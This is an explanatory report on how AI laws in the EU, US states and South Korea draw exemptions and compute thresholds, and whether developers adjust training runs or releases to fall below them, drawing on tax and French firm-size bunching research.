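# Will firms reshape their AI releases to qualify for regulatory exemptions?

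## What AI laws exempt and where they draw the lines

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) seldom place the same duties on every developer. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, frees many open-source developers from documentation work, excludes scientific research, and applies its strictest rules on models only to those trained with the most computing power. California, New York and South Korea also set limits based on computing power and, in some cases, revenue. An exemption, or carve-out, frees some firms, models or uses from all or part of a law's duties. A threshold is a number, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, above which duties apply. Developers have some control over whether these duties apply to them, so an exemption can affect what they build and how they release it.

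A hypothetical company plans to train a language model using 1.2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and sell it in both Europe and the United States. It has not decided whether to let outsiders download the model. In the EU, a training run of that size would put the model in the Act's most regulated class, so the company would have to notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Cutting the run by a fifth would bring it below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A free and open-source licence would then spare the company from preparing a set of technical documents, an exemption that isn't available above the threshold. The company could also launch in the United States first and in Europe later. California's comparable threshold is 10^26 operations, and the run would be well below that at either size.

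All of these choices are lawful and have ordinary commercial reasons. Smaller training runs cost less, open models attract outside developers, and many firms launch at home first. An outsider who sees the company stop at 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP cannot easily tell whether it wanted to save money or avoid the rules.

### Models, compute, providers and markets

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training on data. A model has open weights if its developer lets others download those numbers, even if the licence restricts what they can do with them. Open source requires more, including the legal freedom to use, change and share the model. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. EU law treats models and systems separately and has different exemptions for each.

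Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream products. Few developers could confidently tell from that wording whether their models qualify, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Training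 a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow task. The same applies to a model that only sharpens images. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission changed the threshold during drafting. Several models on its earlier list of reference examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission chose to exclude them because they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

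The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU by any route, including a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection through which other software calls the model). Internal use can also count if the firm relies on the model for a process essential to a product it sells, or if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. The duties apply wherever the firm has its headquarters. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, which the Commission interprets as those where the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

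### The carve-outs in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It widened the reliefs for smaller companies and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses or safety functions. It did not change the exemptions for open source and research or the two compute thresholds.

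| Law and carve-out | Trigger | Duties lifted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: open-source systems | Free and open-source licence; system not high-risk, prohibited or subject to disclosure rules | The whole Act | 2 February 2025 |
| EU: open-source general-purpose models | Free and open-source licence, public weights and key information, no systemic risk | Documentation for authorities and for downstream firms; EU representative | 2 August 2025 |
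| EU: research | Scientific research and development as the sole purpose | The whole Act | 2 February 2025 |
| EU: 10^23 FLOP | Training compute at or below the line | General-purpose model duties, as an indication only | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Training compute at or below the line | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity, unless the Commission designates the model | 2 August 2025 |
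| EU: small firms | Small or medium-sized enterprise, or "small mid-cap" | Full-length documentation for high-risk systems; parts of quality management for the smaller group | With the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: "not high-risk" systems | Use on the sensitive list, but the provider finds no significant risk | High-risk requirements; a written assessment and short registration remain | 2 December 2027 |
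| California: SB 53 | No model above 10^26 FLOP; or revenue of $500 million or less, affiliates included | All frontier duties; or only the published safety framework and risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act as amended | No model above 10^26 FLOP; or revenue of $500 million or less | Safety duties on large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Training compute below 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and risk management for the most powerful systems | 22 January 2026 |
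| US federal executive order | State AI laws that federal officials judge too burdensome | None directly | 11 December 2025 |

The American and Korean compute thresholds for the strictest model rules are ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls in the EU's top class but outside the frontier statutes of California, New York and South Korea, so a developer that cares only about the American rules can use far more compute before they apply. The American laws also have a revenue threshold, which a company cannot adjust model by model. New York's legislators first tied the RAISE Act's duties to spending on compute, then amended it to use a revenue test close to California's. South Korea's threshold is set in an enforcement decree rather than the statute, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament.

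Federal law may eventually exempt developers from state AI laws, but it does not yet. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute; that takes Congress or a court. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A developer that expects federal law to override the state rules has less reason to reorganize around them now.

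The EU's compute thresholds leave the Commission some discretion. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or will foreseeably pass it, must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue at the same time that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, when the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that cuts its training run to 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption that the duties apply, but has no guarantee of exemption. How much protection this gives depends on how often the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold.

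A system's release date can also exempt it. Under Article 111 as amended, the high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model without new certification as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with a nearly finished CV-sorting tool in the autumn of 2027 will therefore have a reason to release it before 2 December, when the rules start to apply, and to avoid changing the design afterwards.

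Relief for smaller firms mostly lightens a duty rather than removing it. Small and medium-sized firms, and small mid-caps, the next size up, may use a simplified form for a high-risk system's technical file. Only small and medium-sized firms may also simplify parts of their quality-management system, and only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, a condition meant to exclude firms that are small only on paper.

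### Why legislators wrote them in

Innovation is the reason EU legislators give most often. In the recitals, the numbered explanations that accompany an EU law, they say that open-source AI contributes to research and economic growth, and they justify the research exemption by the freedom of science. The Commission also argues for the open-source exemption on the grounds that open models already provide transparency by being open. This argument fits the exemption rather well. The exemption removes the requirement for documents that published weights and model information can partly replace, but it still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, which nobody can recover by downloading a model.

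The size reliefs are meant to keep the rules proportionate, since a fixed amount of paperwork weighs more on a firm of thirty people than on one of thirty thousand. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended several of these reliefs to small mid-caps for two reasons. Such firms tend to grow and innovate faster than smaller ones while facing similar administrative burdens, and a company that outgrew the old definition became subject to the rules for large enterprises all at once. The amendment softens that jump for firms just above the old limit, but firms that outgrow the new limit now face a smaller jump of their own.

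Scarce enforcement capacity is harder to find as a stated reason for any one exemption, but its influence shows in the compute test and, more plainly, in the delays to the high-risk rules. The Commission chose a compute test partly because many actors have to work out whether the Act covers them and need conditions that are simple to check. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and had published only one by October 2026. The Omnibus cites those missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as grounds for postponing the high-risk rules.

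The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. They began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For the year before enforcement began, the Commission had promised to treat firms that signed its voluntary code of practice, but did not yet fully follow it, as acting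 in good faith. A developer that misjudged an exemption that year ran little risk of an EU fine, so its release decisions from then are poor evidence of how developers behave when a mistake can lead to one.

### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which reduces duties within the letter of the law, from evasion, which breaks the law. If the company planning the 1.2 × 10^25 run completes it but reports 0.9 × 10^25 to the AI Office, it has evaded the Act. Stopping at 0.96 × 10^25 because the model is good enough would be avoidance at most, and many legislators would not object. The difficult cases are those where a firm complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

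*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for weaknesses in the AI Act the way a security team tests its own software. It lists only tactics that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent and make economic sense, and calls them "avoision", a term from earlier legal scholarship. To support the economic case, it cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. These are upper figures, so they are a poor guide to a typical firm's costs.

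The test of intent is the least reliable because the Act has two declared aims, to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and one release can serve the first while undermining the second. A company that gives away a capable model under a generous licence, and skips the documentation as a result, is doing what the open-source exemption encourages. Whether that is avoision depends on how much the public gets in return. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation, and that courts, which had not yet interpreted the Act, may rule out some of the tactics they describe. They also found little documented avoision of the Act itself, so they rely on precedents from other fields. Their paper is best read as a list of tactics available to firms, and it leaves open how often firms will use them.

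They sort the moves into three tiers, by how much of the Act still applies afterwards. In the first, a firm escapes the law's scope altogether. It might place a human adviser between the AI's output and the customer and argue that no AI system made the decision, or embed the AI in conventional rule-based software. It might also run the model abroad and send only a person's conclusions into the EU, although a recital extends the Act to foreign systems whose output the provider intends for use there. Seed producers set a precedent when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. They turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them similar crops outside the legal definition. Arguments from geography have a weaker record. Google argued that Illinois's biometric data law did not cover processing on its remote servers, but the court declined to dismiss the case, noting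 that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

Firms in the second tier stay within the law's scope and fit themselves into an exemption. They favour the research and open-source provisions, while sharing little of value with anyone else. Japan's whaling fleet long used an international exemption for scientific research in a similar way, killing about 330 whales a year. Such claims can fail, as they did for several defendants in American patent cases who pleaded experimental use for work that served their revenue.

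The third tier covers firms that accept regulation but choose a lighter category of it. A firm can do this by staying under 10^25 FLOP, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one that would itself have crossed that threshold, if the rules for counting compute allow it. It can also change how it describes a product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam-scoring software as an example of a high-risk system, whereas a general-purpose model that schools happen to use faces fewer requirements. Yew and colleagues expect firms to market some education products as general-purpose models.

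Firms can also choose their role, and the provider of a high-risk system has far more duties than the business that uses it. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, the original developer must then help with documentation and technical access or face a fine. The developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, and on a literal reading a sentence in the terms of use would be enough.

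## Why a firm would move to the exempt side of a line

Changing a product or a plan to fit an exemption costs money, and a firm has reason to do it only when the duties it avoids would cost more. The incentive depends largely on whether those duties all apply as soon as the firm crosses the line or increase gradually beyond it.

### Notches and kinks

Under the EU's compute rule, a developer's total cost of complying with the law is flat until its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, then jumps to a higher level and stays there, because a model one operation over the threshold brings its developer the same duties as a model far above it. Economists call that jump a notch. If the law instead charged a small fee for every operation above the threshold, the cost would start to rise gradually at the threshold, and economists call that change in slope a kink.

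Taxes have many notches. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim half of the first $2,000 they saved, but only a fifth at $30,001, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600.

With a notch, some positions just above the line are worse than staying at the line. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied Pakistan's income tax, which applied the rate for each bracket to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who earned one rupee over that line owed about 7,500 rupees more in tax, and had to earn roughly 8,000 more to get back to the same take-home pay. Anyone inside that range could have worked less and kept more, so if people could adjust freely, the range would be empty,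 however much they valued work or money. A kink leaves no such range, because each extra rupee earned adds only a fraction of a rupee in tax.

A developer's case is slightly different, since extra compute buys a better model. But near the size it would have chosen without the rule, the last few per cent of compute bring in only about as much as they cost, so giving them up costs almost nothing, unlike compliance. Any notch therefore creates a range above the line, perhaps a very narrow one, where a developer does better by dropping back to the exempt side.

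### How economists measure the response

When firms drop back below a line, unusually many end up just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching and have used it to study taxes, social insurance, education and regulation. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for bunching at kinks in the American income tax and found clear evidence of it at only two. Notches cause more bunching than kinks. In 2008 Pakistan changed its tax schedule for wage earners, in effect replacing each notch with kinks. The bunching that Kleven and Waseem had found at the old notches disappeared, and there was little or none at the new kinks.

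They began their estimate for notches by counting taxpayers in bins 100 rupees wide. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around each threshold. The curve predicts how many taxpayers would have been in each omitted bin without the notch. The bunching is the surplus of actual over predicted taxpayers below the line, and the missing mass is the shortfall above it.

The size of the surplus shows how far people moved. If the curve predicts 100 taxpayers in each bin near the line and the surplus is 2,000, the bunchers came from about the first twenty bins above the line. The one who moved furthest must have been almost indifferent between moving and staying put. Researchers can write that indifference as an equation linking the size of the notch to how easily people change their incomes. Tax researchers know the notch from the statute and solve for the ease of adjustment.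 Researchers studying a regulation usually start with an estimate of what it costs a firm to shrink and solve for the cost of the rule.

Many taxpayers don't move even when they would gain by it. Of those the curve predicted in the pointless range, 50% to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners were still there. Kleven and Waseem treat that share as a measure of friction, such as ignorance of the tax schedule or a job with fixed hours, and infer that if 80% are stuck, bunching would be five times larger without friction. AI developers probably know the law better than most Pakistani taxpayers did, but they plan large training runs months ahead, which also makes it harder to move.

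Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, showed that the amount of bunching alone is not enough to measure how responsive people are, because many of them may have been there even without the rule. For a kink, they reproduced the same distribution of incomes with three different degrees of responsiveness, the largest four times the smallest. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how the population would have looked without the rule. Weak assumptions can be enough. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) applied them to a kink in the Norwegian tax system and often obtained narrow ranges for responsiveness.

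Rounding can also create a pile-up at a threshold. Almost 60% of Pakistan's self-employed reported their income in even thousands, and the tax thresholds were themselves round numbers, so some people would have reported income exactly at a threshold even without a tax reason. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the pile-ups at similar round numbers that were not thresholds. The 10^25 threshold is also a round number, and outsiders who estimate the compute of an undisclosed training run may well round their estimates.

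AI data are also scarce. The Pakistani study had about a million tax returns a year, while there were only 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, according to a tally cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). That is too few to fit a curve with any confidence. Evidence on training compute is needed to tell whether models cluster just below that line.

Sometimes several rules share one line. Pakistani wage earners below 500,000 rupees could also skip filing a return under certain conditions, so those who clustered there may have been avoiding paperwork. In AI law, frontier duties start at 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and South Korea, and the EU's 10^25 line also ends the open-source exemption for models. A cluster under either number would not show which duty the developers were avoiding.

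### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and chosen to be easy to follow. Let C* be the training compute a developer would choose if no law applied, and let T be the threshold, somewhere below C*. Going over the threshold costs F in compliance. Training with a different amount of compute, C, loses the developer

(k/2) × (ln(C/C*))²

in profit. The natural logarithm, ln, makes the loss depend on the ratio between the two amounts. Squaring it makes small departures cheap and large ones expensive, and k sets the scale. If k is $400 million, using 10% less compute than ideal costs about $2.2 million and using half as much costs $96 million. If k is $40 million, perhaps because better data can make up for much of the missing compute, each loss is a tenth as large.

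The developer has two sensible options. It can train at C*, lose nothing on the model and pay F. Or it can stop exactly at T, since going any lower only adds to the loss, and give up (k/2)(ln(C*/T))². Stopping is cheaper when

(k/2) × (ln(C*/T))² < F.

Multiplying both sides by 2/k, taking the square root and undoing the logarithm gives

C*/T < exp(√(2F/k)).

If F is $10 million and k is $400 million, then 2F/k is 0.05, its square root is 0.22, and the limit is about 1.25. If k is instead $40 million, the limit is about 2.0.

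| Ideal compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Loss from stopping at the threshold, k = $400m | Loss from stopping at the threshold, k = $40m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.6m | $0.7m |
| 1.5 | $33m | $3.3m |
| 2 | $96m | $9.6m |
| 3 | $241m | $24m |
| 5.4 | $569m | $57m |

The company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would stop at the EU's threshold in either case, because both losses are below $10 million. If it had planned a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations and k were $400 million, it would go ahead and comply, because stopping would cost it almost $14 million.

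Because of the square root in the formula, even a small compliance bill can affect some developers, while a much larger one raises the limit only modestly. With k at $400 million, a bill of only $100,000 would still move developers whose ideal is within about 2% of the line. Raising the bill from $10 million to $40 million raises the limit only from 1.25 to 1.56. If the developer facing a $10 million bill thinks there is an even chance that the Commission will designate its model anyway, stopping saves only half of F on average. The limit then falls from 1.25 to 1.17, and the company with the 1.2 × 10^25 plan would cross the line instead of stopping.

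The formula also shows that an empty range would reveal only the ratio of F to k. Suppose an observer found no models between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and that developers all had the same k. The observer could conclude that F was about 2.5% of k, but could not tell whether complying with the rule was expensive, or whether it was inexpensive and developers could easily use less compute.

Growth in training compute matters more than any of this. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, a figure that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also cites. A developer whose ideal run is 1.2 times the threshold this year would, at 4.5-fold growth, want 5.4 times the threshold next year, and the last row of the table shows what it would then lose by holding back. If k is $400 million, its ideal run takes a little under two months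 to grow through the range where stopping at the threshold is more profitable. If k is $40 million, that takes five or six months. A developer that trains one big model a year has about a 15% chance of landing in that range in the first case and about a 50% chance in the second.

A fixed compute threshold would therefore delay a leading developer's crossing by at most one model generation. Once the developer has crossed, it has already written its safety procedures, so F is lower for its next model and it has less reason to return to the exempt side. Developers are more likely to keep bunching below the line if their budgets are flat, or if they find ways to improve a model that the law doesn't count as training compute.

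### What compliance costs, and what a breach costs

There is no published estimate of F for a model at the EU's 10^25 line. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of 17% of development costs and €400,000, but these come from a 2021 dispute over a draft of the AI Act that had no chapter on general-purpose models. They cover high-risk systems such as CV-sorting tools.

The 17% comes from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies for the Commission. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only when a company meets none of the Act's requirements in its normal business. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published a much higher cost estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS believes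 he applied the 17% to all AI investment. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated".

The €400,000 was Mueller's upper figure for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk system. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality-management system, the internal procedures for checking and documenting a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. It suspects that Mueller added the top of that range to one year's maintenance. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) recounts that Commission staff left this item out of their own estimate because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. Each position is reasonable for some firms. A maker of medical devices will have these procedures, but a ten-person start-up selling recruitment software may well not, and the start-up has more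 to gain from an exemption. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cited both figures.

Most newer estimates come from organizations that have taken a side in the debate. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association that wants parts of the Act delayed, puts the cost of compliance at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which also argues for taking more time, estimates that a 50-person firm whose industrial AI tool counts as high-risk would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year. In November 2025, the Commission estimated that simpler rules for smaller firms, including lighter technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital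 Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates behind the Omnibus "overly simplistic and one-sided".

Official figures can also be too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* compared the official estimate for a Californian rule on risk assessments, 120 hours of work in the first year, with estimates from three chatbots acting as compliance officers. Two of the chatbots estimated 400 to 580 hours, and the third estimated 90 to 250. Chatbot estimates are poor evidence of how long the work would really take, but the official figure is also an estimate.

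These sums matter to a firm with a few million euros in revenue, but they are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $41 million to train. It also cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about $1 billion for the frontier models of 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation. The hypothetical $10 million would be about a quarter of the GPT-4 estimate and 1% of the 2024 figure. For a leading developer, any launch delay caused by the duties would probably cost more than the paperwork.

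A firm also has to weigh the penalty. Yew and colleagues compare compliance costs with the Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, that maximum is for prohibited practices. A firm that wrongly claims an exemption for a high-risk system would normally face a maximum of €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for providers of general-purpose models, but their breach must be intentional or negligent, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

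For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €60 million. If complying cost €10 million, ignoring the duty would be cheaper on average only if the chance of the maximum fine were below one in six. For a company with a turnover under €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so the break-even chance rises to two in three. Both calculations understate the cost of ignoring the law, because the authorities can also order the company to comply after fining it.

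Fines can also create notches. The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cap most fines on small mid-caps at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million for breaching the high-risk rules, but the maximum rises to €15 million once it outgrows the category.

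American penalties are much smaller. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If compliance cost $10 million, a single $1 million fine would be cheaper, though a developer would also have to consider repeat violations and its customers' reaction.

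### When to expect a large response

For a firm that is willing to break the law, an exemption is worth the smaller of the compliance costs and the expected penalty. An expensive duty that the firm doesn't expect anyone to enforce therefore gives it little reason to redesign a release. For a law-abiding firm, the exemption is worth the full compliance costs, whether or not the duty is enforced.

Weak verification also affects what firms report. In Saez's data, one of the two kinks where taxpayers bunched was in a tax credit for low earners. The bunching there came entirely from the self-employed, and he shows that simple tax evasion could explain it. In Pakistan, too, the self-employed bunched more than wage earners, whose employers report their pay to the tax authority. If a regulator cannot check a developer's compute total, the easiest way for the developer to qualify for an exemption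 is to declare a lower total. More models would then be declared below the line without any developer having trained a smaller one.

How easily a firm can adjust depends on what it has to change. Slemrod's ordering, which fits much of the tax evidence, is that people most readily shift the timing of a transaction, then how they account for it, and only then what they actually do. By that ordering, the easiest response to the AI Act would be to launch a high-risk system before the rules start to apply. The next easiest would be to describe a product or count its compute in a favourable way, and the hardest would be to train a smaller model. Slemrod also distinguishes lines based on a quantity, such as income or compute, from lines based on a characteristic, such as whether a licence counts as open source. Bunching estimates suit the first kind. Licences and product descriptions have no scale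 along which to count firms, so the evidence has to come from what companies changed and when.

Finally, customers' demands may give a firm less reason to seek an exemption. If a bank will not buy a model without a risk assessment, the developer has to write one whether or not the model is exempt, so the exemption spares it only the other duties. A developer that sells on having the most capable model also gives up far more by staying below the threshold than one whose customers mainly want a low price.

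## Staying below a size limit: evidence from labour, tax and financial law

Governments have tied legal duties to firm size for decades, so economists studying size limits have tax returns, payroll records and bank balance sheets, which provide far more data than anyone has on AI models. A firm near a limit can make a real response, such as hiring fewer people, or a reporting response, which changes only the number it declares. The two look the same in a graph of firm sizes, and researchers can tell them apart only with a second measurement that the firm did not choose.

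### France's 50-employee line

French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, they had to set up a works council (an elected staff committee with a budget and paid time for its work), create a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and follow a costlier procedure when dismissing ten or more people at once.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and focused on manufacturers. The number of firms fell smoothly with size until just below 50 employees, where it rose before dropping. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

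Garicano and colleagues then estimated what the rules cost. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so the number of firms falls by a roughly constant percentage for every 1% increase in size. In France, the curve had the same slope above 50 employees as below, but it was lower above 50. From the gap, they inferred that the rules acted like a 2.3% tax on the wages of everyone in a firm above that size.

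The jump in cost at the threshold was much smaller. Their model puts it at about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, because part of the cost they attribute to the extra workers is initially offset. At the average wage they use, that is about €6,700, or 0.4% of the payroll of a 50-person firm. The cost then grows with each worker, and by their estimate a firm that would otherwise have had up to 58 employees did better to stop at 49.

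Garicano and colleagues estimate that France's size-based labour rules reduce its GDP by 3.4%, a figure that critics of French labour law often quote. That estimate assumes wages are slow to fall. If wages adjusted freely, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it money that firms above the size limit spend on complying with the rules. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms would be only about 0.02% of GDP. So by these estimates, firms that stay small to avoid the rules do little damage to the economy unless wages are rigid.

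### Did the firms have 49 employees?

Garicano and colleagues' main measure of a firm's size was the number of staff it reported on its tax return. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that number from payroll records. French employers must declare every job to the social security system, with its start and end dates and its hours, and risk heavy fines for errors. The researchers averaged the number of people each firm employed at the end of each quarter, as the tax form requires. The spike at 49 disappeared in the rebuilt figures.

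Payroll records and tax returns disagree for many firms, including those with nothing to gain, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove cheating. Among firms well below 50 employees, about half declared fewer people on the tax form than their payroll records imply. At 50, that share rose to about 70%. If the extra 20 points are deliberate, roughly one firm in five at the threshold was underreporting its headcount to stay below it.

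Deliberate under-reporting is the most likely explanation for the gaps between true and declared size. The share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on, always at the size where the omission brings the declared number to 49. In their longer working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu found smaller peaks of the same kind among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. If the payroll figures were merely noisy, over-reporting would have shown similar jumps, but it did not.

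Firms had a reason to keep the headcount on their tax forms low, even though that number has no legal effect on the works council. The labour code instead uses full-time equivalents, counting part-timers by their hours. This legal number is hard to work out, and neither the staff nor a union outside the firm can see the contracts they would need. The declared number is often public, so a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council can find it online.

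In practice, whether firms met these duties depended on the size they declared. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when true size did. Profit-sharing followed the same pattern. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not filed the report that a works council election requires. This was an easy way to evade the labour code, because firms did not have to hide workers or forge contracts.

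Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much. They pointed to fines, prison sentences and 2,190 inspectors, and to signs of real adjustment just below the line, such as longer hours and more investment per worker. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the tax authority has no reason to check the headcount, because it doesn't use it to calculate most taxes. For one local tax that has depended on headcount since 2010, the fine was €200 per missing worker. Misreporting also weakens the evidence on investment, because if a firm with 53 workers declares 49, dividing its investment by 49 overstates its investment per worker.

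Garicano and colleagues have a better defence in the payroll data, which they also analysed. The drop at 50 employees was less clear there, but their cost estimate stayed about the same because it rests mainly on the lower number of firms at every size above 50. But their full-time-equivalent figures left out almost a quarter of jobs, mostly short or badly paid ones. When Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt the count with those jobs included, they found no break at 50. The estimate also assumes full compliance, which is hard to defend when so many larger firms had no works council. The 2.3% is probably higher than what the average firm above the threshold paid.

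Firms that under-reported their size did not grow more slowly afterwards than other firms of the same true size. This is evidence against the idea that the size limit held back their growth, at least once they had turned to under-reporting as a cheaper way to deal with it.

### The five-year rule

France enacted the PACTE law in May 2019 to make growth less daunting for small firms. Since January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a staff threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. A full calendar year below the threshold resets the count, and the firm needs another five years at or above it before the duties apply. The law also regrouped many thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and extended one method of counting staff to more rules. The five-year rule covers profit-sharing but not the works council, which still has its own count in the labour code.

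The rule spares a firm that takes on extra people for one busy year, and a firm that wants to stay exempt no longer has to watch its headcount every month. It also creates a new way to avoid the duties, since a firm could dip below 50 employees once every five years and never become liable.

France Stratégie, a research body attached to the prime minister's office, looked for effects of staff-size thresholds on firms in Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?* The 2018 tax returns showed 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50. The payroll data showed no cluster just below 50, before or after the law. France Stratégie trusts the payroll data because a third of tax returns don't give a number of employees.

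The gap in the tax returns has narrowed. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and by 2022 the figure was 52. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest two causes. Managers may worry less about a threshold whose obligations take five years to apply, and since 2018 the agency that collects social contributions has sent each firm an official count of its staff. Managers who have received that count may hesitate to declare a lower number. The timing favours this second explanation for at least part of the change, because the gap began to close in 2018 and 2019, before the five-year rule applied.

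The researchers did find a possible effect below the 50-employee threshold. In an average year, France had about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a smooth power law would predict. If all of them had grown past 50, the country would have had 15% more firms above the threshold in 2018 and 13% more in 2022. The researchers call the effect modest and acknowledge that other economic forces could cause departures from the power law. The estimate also assumes that firm sizes would follow a power law without the rules.

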